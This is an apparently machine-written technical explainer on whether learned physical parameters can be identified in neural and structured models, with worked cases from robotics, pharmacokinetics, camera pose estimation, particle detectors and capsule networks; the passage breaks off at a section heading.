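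Excitation is variation that makes a parameter's effect visible in the data. Turning the arm provides the excitation needed to distinguish the camera's position from the pivot's, but no amount of turning determines the direction of the middle axes. It therefore helps to know which kind of indeterminacy is present before running more experiments.

The amount of excitation matters too. Two different arm angles are enough if the data are perfect, but measurement errors have a larger effect when the angles are close together. Turning the arm by an angle δ moves the camera by 2 sin(δ/2) times its distance from the pivot. A 1-millimetre error in measuring that movement causes an error in the camera's position relative to the pivot of 0.7 millimetres for a 90-degree turn and 11.5 millimetres for a 5-degree turn.

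### Rank and condition number

For larger models, a computer can do the counting. The sensitivity matrix J has a column for each parameter and a row for each output value in the data set. Each entry is the derivative of that output with respect to that parameter, which training software can already compute. If some combination of parameter changes has no effect on any output, the rank of J is smaller than the number of parameters.

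For independent Gaussian noise with variance σ², the Fisher information matrix is JᵀJ/σ². Each eigenvector is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue measures how quickly the fit worsens along that direction. The standard error of an unbiased estimate along an eigenvector is at least one divided by the square root of the eigenvalue, so if the eigenvalue is zero, the data put no limit on the error. The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest.

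The next table applies this to the camera. As before, the positions x have zero mean and unit covariance. The noise variance is one, angles are in radians, and the eigenvalues are averages per observation.

| Arm angles in the data | Eigenvalues | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0° only | 5, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 3 |
| 0° and 5° | 5.0, 2.0, 2.0, 0.0011, 0.00095, 0 | 5 |
| 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° | 4.7, 1.3, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 5 |

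The rank is the same for a 5-degree turn as for a full circle. But once a convention has removed the zero, the condition number is about 5,000 for the small turn and less than 5 for the full circle. Someone who moves the arm by only 5 degrees needs about a thousand times as many observations to get the same precision along the weakest direction as someone who moves it through the full circle.

The test can mislead because the condition number changes with the units, for instance when lengths go from metres to millimetres. The derivatives also describe only the neighbourhood of one setting, so the test misses distant settings that give the same output. If a program stores a mass as s², for example, s and −s give the same mass even though the rank is full. The true values are usually unknown before training, so it is sensible to repeat the calculation at several plausible settings.

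If the network has a flexible component, its weights need columns as well, because changing them may have the same effect as changing a named parameter. *Neural Network Augmented Physics Models for Systems with Partially Unknown Dynamics* (2019), for example, models a slider-crank (a mechanism that turns rotation into sliding) and uses a neural network for the unknown part of its motion. A sensitivity analysis indicated that one of the lengths and one of the masses should not be learned together. Training converged with suitable sets of parameters, and the length could be checked with a ruler.

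### Profile likelihood

To compute a profile likelihood, the analyst fixes one parameter at each value in a grid spanning its whole range, refits everything else, and records the best fit. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², the values for which the sum of squared errors stays within 3.84σ² of its minimum form an approximate 95 percent confidence interval.

For the thermometer with a single offset, 100 readings and noise of 0.5 degrees, the sum of squared errors rises by 100 times the squared distance from the best offset, so the interval extends about 0.1 degrees to each side. With two offsets, c₂ can compensate for any value of c₁, so the profile of c₁ is flat. A profile that rises, but too slowly to reach the threshold within a plausible range, indicates a practical problem instead. One can draw the same curve from simulated data before an experiment.

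In *A Physics-Chemistry-Informed Neural Network (PCINN) for Real-Time Spatial-ALD Coverage Prediction*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied both tests to a structured model of a coating process in which gas molecules stick to a moving surface and some leave again. A small flexible network estimates the gas concentration at the surface, and a fixed chemical equation with trainable constants does the rest of the calculation. The constant for sticking appears only as a product with the concentration, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the predictions unchanged. The Fisher matrix had eigenvalues of about 33,000, about 110, and zero apart from rounding error.

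Molecules leave the surface at a rate of ν exp(−E/k_BT), where ν is a constant prefactor, E is the energy that holds a molecule to the surface, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, and T is the absolute temperature. At a single temperature, a larger E can compensate exactly for a larger ν. Hu and colleagues therefore simulated four temperatures from 300 to 360 kelvin, which separates the two in principle, but only weakly. If ν is ten times too large and E is 0.065 electronvolts too high, the rate is correct near the middle of the range, about 20 percent too low at 300 kelvin, and 22 percent too high at 360.

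Eight training runs with different random seeds agreed on E = 0.711 electronvolts, with a standard deviation of 0.002, but the true value was 0.774. In all eight runs, the base-10 logarithm of ν started at 12 and ended at 11.998, although its true value was 13. When the researchers started the logarithm at 11, 12 and 13, it stayed close to each starting value, and E came out at 0.652, 0.711 and 0.769. The predictions were excellent in all three cases. So the eight runs agreed on E because they had started from the same value of ν.

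The profile gave a 95 percent interval of 12.85 to 13.43 for the logarithm of ν. This contains the true value and excludes 12, so the data held some information that gradient descent had not used. With ν fixed at its true value, the learned E was 0.776. Repeating a training run with new seeds is common practice, but it can't replace a profile. The repeated runs should at least vary the starting values of the named parameters as well.

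### Energies without a zero or a scale

*Symplectic ODE-Net* (2019) presents a network that learns a pendulum's inertia, its potential energy and the effect of a motor from simulated movements. When the training data included the pendulum's momentum, the learned inertia matched the true value, but the learned potential energy was off by a constant. The force depends only on the slope of the potential energy, so the constant cannot be determined from the pendulum's movements. A fair comparison of the learned and true potential energy has to set both to zero at the same point first, such as the bottom of the swing.

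With velocities in place of momenta, the data could not fix the overall scale of the inertia, potential energy and motor gain. The pendulum's acceleration was −15 sin q + 3u, where q is its angle and u the motor input. An inertia of α, a potential energy of 15α(1 − cos q) and a motor gain of 3α produce this acceleration for every α. The true α was 1/3, but the network learned a value of about 0.93. Its predictions were still correct, and a controller that used the learned energy brought the pendulum upright. Knowing the motor input didn't determine α because the network also learned the gain. Fixing the gain at its true value of 1 would have forced α to be 1/3.

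Lutter and colleagues point out a similar freedom in their Lagrangian network. Multiplying a Lagrangian by a nonzero constant, or adding a constant to it, gives another valid Lagrangian for the same motion. They add a penalty on the size of the weights to select one solution. However, the scale is free only when the forces are unknown. Their network had to reproduce known torques, and doubling the Lagrangian doubles every predicted torque, so the data in their experiments should have fixed the scale without the penalty. When the forces are unknown, the penalty selects one scale, but there is no reason to expect it to be the true one.

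### Which masses a robot's movements reveal

Robot arms are the best-studied case, because the torques depend on the masses in an unusually simple way. Each link has ten inertial parameters: its mass, three products of mass and centre-of-mass position, and six entries of its rotational inertia. If π lists them all, then

torque = Y(q, q̇, q̈)π

where the matrix Y depends only on the motion. Y is therefore the sensitivity matrix, and its rank is the same whatever the true masses are. Roboticists call a smallest set of combinations that determines all the torques the base parameters. Standard matrix decompositions can find such a set numerically, as *A Geometric Method for Base Parameter Analysis in Robot Inertia Identification* (2025) notes.

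Wensing, Niemeyer and Slotine (2017), in *Observability in Inertial Parameter Identification*, describe every undetectable parameter change as a series of transfers of inertia between neighbouring links. For example, if a thin rod lies exactly along the axis of a hinge, every movement needs the same torques whether the rod belongs to the link before the hinge or the link after it. Torque measurements therefore cannot determine which link contains the rod's mass. The PUMA 560, a classic industrial arm with six joints, has 60 link parameters and 36 identifiable combinations. The SCARA, an arm that moves parts horizontally and lifts and lowers them, has 40 parameters and only 8 identifiable combinations.

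Wensing and colleagues also simulated a galloping Cheetah 3, a four-legged robot from MIT. Engineers often identify a leg's parameters by clamping it to a table and swinging it. That experiment determines 17 combinations of the parameters, but 21 affect the leg's dynamics when the body is free to move. The parameters from the clamped leg predicted other clamped data without error, so a test set from the same table would not have revealed the missing combinations. On the gallop, the typical error in the vertical force on the body was about 60 newtons, partly because a clamped leg gives no information about its total mass. The predicted knee torque was still exactly right, because the lower leg moves freely enough even on the table.

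In *Batched Differentiable Rigid Body Dynamics in PyTorch for GPU-Accelerated Robot Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) recovered the link masses of a simulated seven-joint arm with an average error of 1.24 percent. They started with masses that were 30 percent off and trained on 10,000 random motions with 5 percent noise in the torques. Only the masses were trainable, which removed most of the ambiguity in advance, because the undetectable transfers generally also change a centre of mass or a rotational inertia.

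Link 2, near the base, was still estimated poorly. Its average error was 5 percent, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 percent for five other links, and its learned mass varied the most between runs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its position, since links near the base move in fewer ways. The reported results leave out link 1, which turns only about a vertical axis, so its weight exerts no torque on its own joint. Errors as low as 1 percent are unlikely when all ten parameters of every link are learned.

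Restricting the parameters to physically possible values doesn't rule out transfers of inertia between links either. In *Encoding Physical Constraints in Differentiable Newton-Euler Algorithm*, Sutanto, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated arm's inertial parameters under increasingly strict rules, from no restrictions to the triangle inequality for moments of inertia. The unrestricted version took 61 passes through the data on average to reach the target accuracy, and the strictest versions took 2. On new movements, the strict versions tracked as well as a controller with the true parameters. This supports the restrictions as an aid to training, but it isn't evidence that any learned mass was correct, because a model with some of its inertia on the wrong link could track just as well.

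In *Reproducible Dynamic Parameter Identification for a Low-Cost Robot Arm*, Oaki, Yamane and colleagues (2026) worked with a real, inexpensive arm. Grouping the parameters into base parameters still left 65 numbers, which the researchers cut to 39 by dropping certain friction terms and products of inertia. The smaller model predicted new movements better in all seven comparisons. But models with similar torque predictions could have an inertia matrix that implied negative kinetic energy in some postures, which makes a controller unstable. The researchers therefore checked the whole inertia matrix in 221,875 postures before accepting a model. Looking for negative numbers in the parameter list would not be reliable, because a base parameter may be a difference between two moments of inertia and can properly be negative.

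The torques were calculated by multiplying motor currents by a catalogue constant and a correction factor of 1.3 that nobody had checked against a torque sensor. Because the equation is linear, torques that were all 10 percent too high would make every learned parameter 10 percent too high, and the fit would be just as good.

### Negative masses in a well-calibrated robot

In *A Unified Calibration Framework for High-Accuracy Articulated Robot Kinematics*, Tobuschat, Duenser and colleagues (2026) calibrated a large industrial robot by measuring the position of its tool with a laser in 4,571 postures. When they located only the robot's base and tool, the average position error was about 7.6 millimetres. The full model reduced the error to 0.027 millimetres on held-out data, but two of its learned masses were negative.

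The masses matter because gravity turns each joint slightly, by an angle that the model calculates as the joint's compliance (its softness) times the torque from gravity. Doubling every mass and halving every compliance leaves all positions unchanged, so the researchers fixed the last mass, which is mostly the tool's, at 1. They also found that the data can't determine the mass of link 1 or the compliance of joint 1, because the axis of joint 1 is vertical and gravity doesn't load it. The four remaining masses came out at 67.0, −13.2, 34.6 and −26.5, and no rescaling can make them all positive.

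Tobuschat and colleagues attribute the negative values to their assumption that each link's centre of mass lies at its midpoint. In a simpler case, suppose a 10-kilogram link has a counterweight that puts its centre of mass 0.1 metres behind the joint, but the model assumes it is 0.25 metres in front. The model then gives the correct torque only if the mass is −4 kilograms. They also tried learning the centres of mass, but this made the problem badly conditioned. They were not aiming for realistic masses, which their position predictions don't need.

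The masses were also stable. The researchers trained the model five times, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time, and the estimate of −26.5 varied by only 0.25. This means the data determine the value under the model's assumptions, even if some of them are wrong. Using an exponential to keep the masses positive would have worsened the fit and hidden the most obvious warning sign, a negative mass, without making the masses correct.

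The same robot shows that changing the model can remove a freedom that looks like pure convention. A fixed turn about a joint's axis can be placed on either side of the joint, like the angle d in the camera example, so standard calibration uses one fewer parameter per joint. Tobuschat and colleagues kept that parameter because their links also expand with heat, in a definite direction within the middle frame. The effect was weak in their data, where the last six singular values of the geometric part (the square roots of the eigenvalues of JᵀJ) dropped sharply. When they increased the thermal expansion in simulated data, the drop shrank and finally vanished. A wider range of temperatures should have the same effect, since the model contains only the product of the expansion coefficient and the temperature difference.

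### A drug that moves between blood and tissue

Bisht and Agarwal (2026), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Chemotherapy Pharmacokinetics*, simulated a drug that moves from the blood plasma into tissue at a rate k₁₂, returns at a rate k₂₁, and leaves the body from the plasma at a rate k_e. Doctors can easily measure the concentration in plasma, but not the one in tissue. After an injection, the plasma concentration is the sum of two decaying exponentials:

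C(t) = A exp(−αt) + B exp(−βt)

With a known dose and perfect data, this curve determines all three rates:

k₂₁ = (Aβ + Bα)/(A + B), k_e = αβ/k₂₁, k₁₂ = α + β − k_e − k₂₁

The rates are therefore structurally identifiable from plasma alone. Bisht and Agarwal then used eight plasma samples with 10 percent noise and repeated the experiment five times. They compared the standard method, which fits the two exponentials directly, with a neural network whose loss included the equations.

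| Rate | True value | Standard fit | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| k_e | 0.50 | 0.49 ± 0.01 | 0.52 ± 0.02 |
| k₁₂ | 1.00 | 0.92 ± 0.22 | 0.88 ± 0.21 |
| k₂₁ | 0.40 | 0.37 ± 0.09 | 0.36 ± 0.06 |

Both methods estimate k_e well and have trouble with k₁₂, so the difficulty lies in the data, not the network. Bisht and Agarwal explain that k₁₂ is a difference between numbers of similar size, which magnifies the errors in those numbers. They call k₁₂ by far the worst-conditioned rate, but k₂₁ varies just as much relative to its size in the standard fit (22 percent for both).

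In a harder version, the enzyme that removes the drug can saturate, so elimination follows V C/(K + C), where V is the maximum rate and K is the concentration at which elimination runs at half that rate. From plasma samples alone, the network learned k₁₂ = 0.02 instead of 1.00 and V = 3.16 instead of 1.50. With these values, almost no drug reaches the tissue and elimination accounts for the fall in plasma concentration, yet the network still fitted the plasma curve well.

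Bisht and Agarwal conclude that this model is non-identifiable from plasma alone, but they haven't proved it. When k₁₂ is zero, no drug reaches the tissue and k₂₁ has no effect on the plasma, so the sensitivity matrix loses rank there, but it need not lose rank at the true values. It could also be that the data contain too little information in practice, or that training got stuck at a poor solution. A profile of k₁₂ could show whether the curve is flat or only shallow, and whether a better fit exists elsewhere.

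Adding tissue measurements helped. With one tissue sample, the estimate of k₁₂ rose to 0.59, but k₂₁ fell to 0.06 and the predicted tissue curve got worse. With a second sample, taken five hours after the first, k₁₂ reached 0.82 ± 0.09 and k₂₁ was 0.40 ± 0.05. The typical error of the tissue curve fell from 0.215 to 0.028 milligrams per litre, although k₁₂ was still about two standard deviations too low.

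## Measuring the distance from the true value during training

Bisht and Agarwal could tell that their estimate of k₁₂ was too low because they had set the true value themselves. A comparison at the end of training gives one number per run. Recording the error throughout training also reveals whether the parameter was still moving at the end, or had come close to the true value and then moved away again. The procedure has four steps:

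1. Decide which differences between the learned and true values don't count because the data can't settle them, and remove those differences with a convention or an alignment.
2. Compute the parameter error before the first training step and at regular intervals afterwards, keeping the true values out of the loss.
3. Plot the parameter error beside the loss.
4. Repeat this from several random starts, for the named parameters too, and report every run.

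### Error formulas

The right formula depends on the kind of parameter. In the table, a hat marks a learned value.

| Parameter | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Offset b | Euclidean distance ‖b̂ − b‖ | (1.76, −0.88) against (2, −1): 0.27 |
| Rotation R in three dimensions | arccos((trace(R̂ᵀR) − 1)/2) | 26.7° against 30° about the same axis: 3.3° |
| Positive scalar m | difference between m̂ and m, divided by m | 0.76 kg against 0.8 kg: 5 percent |
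| Parts in no fixed order | smallest average error over all pairings | 5.1, 0.9, 2.2 against 1, 2, 5: 0.13 |

The rotation formula works because the matrix of a rotation by an angle θ has trace 1 + 2 cos θ, whatever the axis. R̂ᵀR is the rotation between the learned orientation and the true one, so the formula gives the angle between them. *VoxelTTO* (2026), which reconstructs scenes from photographs, uses this angle for camera orientations and Euclidean distance for camera positions. In single precision, the smallest nonzero angle the formula can return is about 0.03 degrees, so measuring smaller errors requires double precision.

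Relative error suits masses and rates, but not an offset whose true value is near zero. It can also be misleading if the program stores the logarithm of a parameter. In the coating study, the learned logarithm of ν was only 8 percent too low, but ν itself was wrong by a factor of ten.

Some components have no natural order, such as the units of a layer or the parts in the object templates of capsule models, so the learned components have to be paired with the true ones before the error is measured. With three components, a program can try all six pairings, and for larger numbers the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing efficiently. But choosing the best pairing also makes wrong values look more accurate. If ten true values and ten learned values are all random numbers between 0 and 1, the average error is 0.33 in the listed order and 0.14 after the best pairing.

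### Procrustes alignment

Suppose three sensors are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a network that uses only the distances between them places them at (3, 1), (4, 1) and (3, 2). Each sensor is off by (3, 1), a distance of 3.16. The network has learned the layout perfectly, but it can't determine the origin because shifting all the sensors together doesn't change the distances between them. Subtracting each set's mean from its positions removes this shift and reduces all three errors to zero.

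The choice of convention affects the measured errors. Suppose the network places two of three sensors correctly but puts the first one 0.9 too far to the right. If the designer makes the first sensor the origin, its error is zero and the other two are off by 0.9. If the designer subtracts the means, the errors are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. Neither result shows that only the first sensor is misplaced, though the second gives it the largest error.

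Procrustes alignment extends this to rotation and scale. *BARF* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives the algorithm for camera positions. For both the true and the learned positions, the program subtracts the mean and divides by the root-mean-square distance from it. It then multiplies the matrix of true positions by the transpose of the matrix of learned positions, and takes the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ of the product. The rotation is UVᵀ, with a change of sign if UVᵀ is a reflection. The program then rotates the learned positions and gives them the scale and mean of the true ones.

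A small error is weaker evidence that the network learned the true values if the points are aligned first. Three points in a plane have six coordinates, and aligning them takes four numbers: two for the shift, one for the rotation and one for the scale. That leaves only two to describe the triangle's shape. If the network had learned an equilateral triangle instead of the right-angled one, alignment would bring the typical error down to 0.17, whatever the triangle's position and size.

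Even randomly placed corners can match the true triangle fairly well after alignment. If each coordinate comes from the same normal distribution, the squared error left after the best alignment is on average half of the true triangle's squared spread about its centre. In one case out of ten, it is less than a tenth of the squared spread. With ten random points, the chance of getting below half is 0.4 percent. A report of the aligned error should therefore include the number of points and, for comparison, the error of random layouts after the same alignment.

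An evaluation should also align only the quantities that the data leave undetermined. Kyriazis (2026), in *Triangulation-Free Bundle Adjustment with Graduated Non-Convexity for Camera Pose Refinement*, studied programs that refine a phone's own estimates of where its camera was. The phone supplies positions in metres in a definite frame, but the standard evaluation aligns shift, rotation and scale, so it ignores errors in all three. Kyriazis also scored the programs without alignment. By this measure, the classical method, which doesn't hold the cameras to the phone's frame, kept nearly all of the phone's error. When the phone's estimates were already accurate, the method's results were further from the truth than those estimates.

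Comparing relations between learned parts is sometimes simpler than aligning the parts with their true values. The rotation from one camera to the next doesn't depend on the choice of world axes, so its error can be measured without aligning the learned axes with the true ones. *JOGS* (2025), which learns a scene and its cameras together, reports relative errors like this alongside absolute ones. The learned scale can still be arbitrary, so *JOGS* aligns it before measuring the errors.

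### Reading the curves

The thermometer has a true offset of 1.5 degrees, but its owner took every reading on sunny afternoons, so the best-fitting offset is 2.0. Training starts from c = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Steps | Learned offset | Loss above its minimum | Parameter error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
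| 20 | 1.98 | 0.0005 | 0.48 |

The loss falls at every step, but the parameter error falls almost to zero and then rises towards 0.5 as the offset passes the true value and approaches 2.0. A curve like this means that the value with the lowest loss isn't the true one, because the data are biased, the equation is wrong, or a flexible component has begun to fit an effect that the parameter should represent.

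If the loss falls while the parameter error stalls, the improvement comes from something other than the named parameter. Different parameter settings may give the same loss, or the loss may depend on the parameter too weakly for gradient descent to move it in the time available. In the coating study, for example, ν hardly left its starting value. Longer training, a different starting value or a profile likelihood can help distinguish these cases.

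When both curves fall and level off near zero from many starting values far from the true one, the data and the training method together recover the parameter, at least under the conditions of the test. Runs that start close to the true value are much weaker evidence, because a parameter that never moved would also end with a small error.

Someone who stops the thermometer's training at step 6 can report an error of 0.02 degrees. But nothing in the loss distinguishes that step, so a user who didn't know the true offset would have no reason to stop there. Using the true value to choose the stopping point makes it a form of supervision, even though it never enters the loss. Choosing the run that lands closest to the true value has the same effect. If ten runs have errors drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average error is about 0.5, but the smallest is typically about 0.09.

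The stopping rule should therefore use only information that would be available if the true values were unknown, such as prediction error on held-out data. It is also legitimate to discard a run for its high loss, which can be measured without the true values. *DURableVS* (Gothoskar, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2022) fitted a model of a robot arm and its cameras to 50 samples from a simulated xArm. Training all the parameters at once gave an average prediction error of 31 pixels. Fitting the cameras first, then the arm, and then training everything together reduced the error to 0.37 pixels, so the first result could be rejected without knowing the arm's true link lengths.

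A low prediction error doesn't mean the learned link lengths are right, though. An earlier paper, *Learning a generative model for robot control using visual feedback* (Gothoskar, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2020), explains that scaling, rotating and shifting the whole learned world leaves the predicted pixels unchanged. Supplying the true camera positions would remove this ambiguity. Without them, one can still compare the ratios between the learned link lengths with the true ratios.

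Tuning can also leak the true values. Kyriazis reports choosing the strength of one penalty while looking at six of the 18 test scenes. Removing the penalty changes the average errors by only 0.001 degrees and 0.05 millimetres, so the leak hardly mattered in this case. Disclosing such a choice and measuring its effect are good practice when separate tuning data aren't available.

### Learning a scene and its cameras together

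A neural radiance field is a network that takes a point in space and gives its colour and density. To predict a pixel, a program adds up the colours along the line of sight through that pixel. Originally, the program needed to know where the camera was for every photograph. Lin and colleagues instead described each camera's position and orientation with six trainable numbers, and trained these together with the network to reduce the difference between predicted and actual pixels. The camera numbers are the named parameters in this model, and the network is a very flexible component.

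Radiance fields capture fine detail by converting each coordinate into sines and cosines of increasing frequency, but this makes camera poses harder to learn. The k-th frequency multiplies the slope of the loss by 2ᵏπ, and the sign of this slope changes rapidly from place to place, so the contributions of different points to a camera's update largely cancel. BARF (bundle-adjusting radiance fields) starts with the low frequencies and phases in the higher ones between training steps 20,000 and 100,000 of 200,000.

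The researchers tested this on eight computer-generated objects with 100 images each, so the true camera positions and rotations were known exactly. They added random errors to the cameras, with standard deviations of 14.9 degrees in rotation and 0.26 units in position, then trained the network and aligned the learned camera positions with the true ones. Alignment in three dimensions adjusts only seven numbers, while the 100 camera positions for each object have 300 coordinates, so a low remaining error is strong evidence that training recovered the cameras' relative positions.

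Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *FA-BARF* with a method that blurs fine detail according to distance instead of phasing it in over time. The table gives averages over the eight objects.

| Method | Rotation error (degrees) | Position error (units) |
|---|---|---|
| All frequencies from the start | 6.17 | 0.113 |
| No added frequencies | 0.20 | 0.0077 |
| BARF | 0.19 | 0.0076 |
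| FA-BARF | 0.15 | 0.0067 |

Better images don't guarantee more accurate camera estimates, even on the same object. The network without added frequencies found the cameras almost as well as BARF, but its images were less sharp. On the chair, FA-BARF raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of image quality, from 31.2 to 36.8 decibels (10 decibels more means a tenth of the squared pixel error), but its position error was about a third larger than BARF's.

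Qian and colleagues also tracked the camera errors during training. FA-BARF brought the rotation error below 0.29 degrees in 40 minutes, while BARF took 90. This is a fair use of the true values, because it compares the speed of the two methods without using those values to decide when to stop training. The averages are less conclusive, because the paper reports one figure per object and no spread over repeated runs. FA-BARF had the lower rotation error on seven of the eight objects, but the difference on the chair was only 0.002 degrees.

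In *OC-GS*, Lee and Benes (2026) study a more restricted problem, in which a fixed camera photographs an object on a turntable that stops at uneven angles. Their scene model is made of many coloured, partly transparent blobs instead of a neural network, but they also train it by gradient descent. All images share one camera, one axis and one pivot, and each image has its own trainable angle. Adding the same amount to every angle would only turn the object, so the program subtracts the average correction.

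The experiment used 100 scanned objects and three random seeds, with starting angles supplied by a pretrained network. Training these angles instead of keeping them fixed improved image quality on unseen views by 7.9 decibels on average, about a sixfold reduction in squared pixel error. But the typical error in the spacing of the angles fell only from 10.1 to 8.5 degrees. Someone who saw only the images could easily have assumed the angles were nearly correct.

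When Lee and Benes started from the exact angles, training the angles reduced the quality of unseen views from 26.0 to 22.9 decibels, although the training images fitted about equally well. The spacing was exact at the start, so any change to it was an error. The error grew, as in the rising part of the thermometer's curve, and a plot of the training loss would not have shown it.

### When the truth is itself an estimate

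For real photographs, someone has to measure or calculate the true camera poses. Lin and colleagues also tested BARF on eight real scenes, starting with every camera in the same place. Its estimates ended 0.57 degrees on average from the reference poses, which came from standard software that matches features between photographs. As Lin and colleagues point out, the comparison shows at most how well BARF agrees with that software.

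Kyriazis used phone recordings of LEGO models with reference poses accurate to roughly 0.5 degrees and 2 millimetres. The phone's own poses differ from the reference by 0.46 degrees on average. BARF, as run in an earlier study, increased this difference to 0.57 degrees, while the best methods reduced it to about 0.22. Kyriazis warns against ranking methods when the differences between them are smaller than the uncertainty of the reference. By that rule, it is unclear even whether BARF made the poses worse.

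The best results are within 0.22 degrees of the reference, which has a stated typical error of 0.5 degrees. Either these results are also wrong by at least 0.28 degrees and share some of the reference's errors, or the reference is more accurate than stated. Only a more accurate measurement of the cameras could show which is true.

The solution for one recording, of a castle, was wrong by 4.9 degrees, about ten times the reference's uncertainty. A scene model trained on these wrong poses still produced better images of held-out views than one trained on the reference poses. Two models trained on identical castle poses differed in image quality by 0.39 decibels, so small differences in image quality can't be used to judge the accuracy of the camera poses.

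### A robot that touches its own hand

In *Robot self-calibration using multiple kinematic chains*, Stepanova, Pajdla and Hoffmann (2019) simulated the upper body of the iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. The robot touched its left palm with its right index finger while both eyes looked at the point of contact. Two lengths, a twist, and the offset of the joint's angle sensor describe each link. The researchers disturbed these parameters, added noise to touch and vision, and then fitted the parameters by least squares, without a neural network. They repeated each experiment ten times and averaged the absolute error of each parameter separately, which avoids mixing millimetres with degrees.

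With touch and both cameras, they could fit all 86 parameters at once. The predicted hand position was wrong by about 2 millimetres after 50 postures and 1 millimetre after 100. In a separate experiment, they fitted only the left arm, using touch alone. The errors in its lengths were mostly between 1 and 10 millimetres, and the errors in the angles near the shoulder were mostly between 0.1 and 1 degree.

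According to the formula for the disturbance, the lengths in the left-arm experiment started at most 0.5 millimetres from their true values, and the sensor offsets at most 2.9 degrees. Fitting therefore made many of the lengths worse, though it generally improved the offsets near the shoulder. The touch noise simulated skin sensors about 5 millimetres apart, which is too coarse to correct errors of half a millimetre. A plot that included the error before the first step would have shown that the lengths got worse, and the designer could then have kept them fixed and fitted only the offsets.

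### A detector that learns its own wire gains

At the GANIL laboratory in France, Lemasson and Rejmund trained networks on particle-detector signals (*Physics-Informed Self-Supervised Learning for Joint Wire Calibration and Interaction Position Reconstruction*, 2026). Each particle passes through two detectors in a row, each with one set of wires for the horizontal position and another for the vertical. The particle induces charge on several neighbouring wires. Each wire has its own gain, a factor that corrects its signal, and there are 255 gains in all. A shared network uses the corrected charges to estimate the particle's position between the wires.

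The loss uses two physical facts in place of known positions. The particle travels in a straight line from the target, so its position in one detector predicts its position in the other. The total charge should also be proportional to the energy that a third instrument measures. Positions depend only on the ratios between neighbouring gains, so the researchers fixed the overall scale by choosing the constant of proportionality. Error is therefore meaningful only for the relative gains.

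Training on four million particles took about half a minute, and by the end the position mismatches and the average gains had levelled off, which shows that training had settled. The true gains are unknown, however, so the error in the learned gains cannot be plotted. The loss also measures position accuracy only roughly, because the particles start from a spot about 0.4 millimetres wide rather than a single point. Even perfect detectors would leave a horizontal mismatch of 0.16 millimetres in the first detector. The learned system reached 0.179 millimetres, compared with 0.193 for the conventional method.

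Lemasson and Rejmund checked the result independently using the shadows of two reference wires, each 0.1 millimetres thick. The estimated position resolution improved from 0.09 ± 0.02 to 0.06 ± 0.01 millimetres at the front wire, and from 0.09 ± 0.02 to 0.05 ± 0.01 millimetres at the back. Each improvement is less than two standard errors, although the resolution improved at both wires. The shadows test the positions, which depend on both the gains and the position network, so a wrong gain could go unnoticed if the network compensates for it. A direct test of the gains would be to multiply one detector wire's recorded signals by 1.2 and train again. That wire's learned gain should then fall by a factor of 1.2 relative to its neighbours.

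## Tests of learned reference frames for objects and viewpoints

A detector wire stays where it was mounted, so one fixed gain can describe it. Objects in photographs are harder to describe because a cup can appear at any position and angle, but its handle stays in the same place on the cup. Capsule networks are therefore designed to store the arrangement of an object's parts in weights and represent the object's position and orientation in activations.

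### Capsules and votes

A capsule is a group of neurons that represents one object or part, including whether it is present and its pose (its position and orientation relative to the viewer). According to the survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022), the idea draws on evidence that people see a scene as a hierarchy of parts and wholes, each with its own coordinate frame. In *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders*, Kosiorek, Sabour and colleagues (2019) explain that weights can store the relation between an object and its part, since it hardly depends on the viewpoint, but activations must represent the relation between the object and the viewer, which changes with every image. *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) likewise describes capsule networks as having part poses that change with the viewpoint while the weight matrices stay the same.

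The network multiplies a part's pose by a learned transform to predict the whole object's pose, and this prediction is the part's vote. For example, a flat face might have its left eye at (−1, 1) and its mouth at (0, −1) in the face's own frame. The centre of the face is then offset by (1, −1) from the eye and by (0, 1) from the mouth, and these two offsets are the learned weights. To vote for the face's position, the network rotates the offset by the part's angle and adds it to the part's position. The vote for the face's orientation is the part's angle.

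| Image | Eye | Mouth | Eye's vote | Mouth's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright face | (4, 4), 0° | (5, 2), 0° | (5, 3), 0° | (5, 3), 0° |
| Face turned by 90° | (4, 2), 90° | (6, 3), 90° | (5, 3), 90° | (5, 3), 90° |
| Upright face, mouth upside down | (4, 4), 0° | (5, 2), 180° | (5, 3), 0° | (5, 1), 180° |

The same two offsets work for the first two images, and the votes agree because the parts form a face. In the third image the votes disagree, although both parts are in their usual places.

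The votes can agree even when the learned offsets differ from the true ones, though. If training had produced (1, 0) and (0, 2), both votes would be (5, 4) for the upright face and (4, 3) for the turned one. The only change is that the face's origin is one unit higher, between the eyes. The middle frame on the turning arm had the same freedom, so anyone comparing the learned offsets with the true ones has to fix the face's origin and axes first.

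In an image with several objects, the network must also assign each part to an object. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017), Sabour, Frosst and Hinton did this with an iterative procedure called routing. Each part starts with equal coupling coefficients to all the candidate objects. The network averages the votes for each object, weighted by these coefficients, and then strengthens the coupling wherever a part's vote agrees with the average. With two candidates, and an agreement of 1 with the first and 0 with the second, a part's coupling to the first rises from 0.5 to 0.73 after one round and, if the agreement stays the same, to 0.88 after two. The coefficients are activations, like the poses. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) points out that they depend on the input image and that backpropagation doesn't learn them.

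That leaves the transforms as the only candidates for named parameters. In the 2017 network they are unrestricted matrices, each of which turns a part's eight numbers into a vote of sixteen numbers. With 1,152 part capsules and ten digit capsules, the matrices contain about 1.5 million weights in total. The design does not require any of the eight numbers to be an angle or a coordinate. The comparison with rotations and offsets describes what the designers hoped the matrices would learn.

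### Squares and triangles with known shapes

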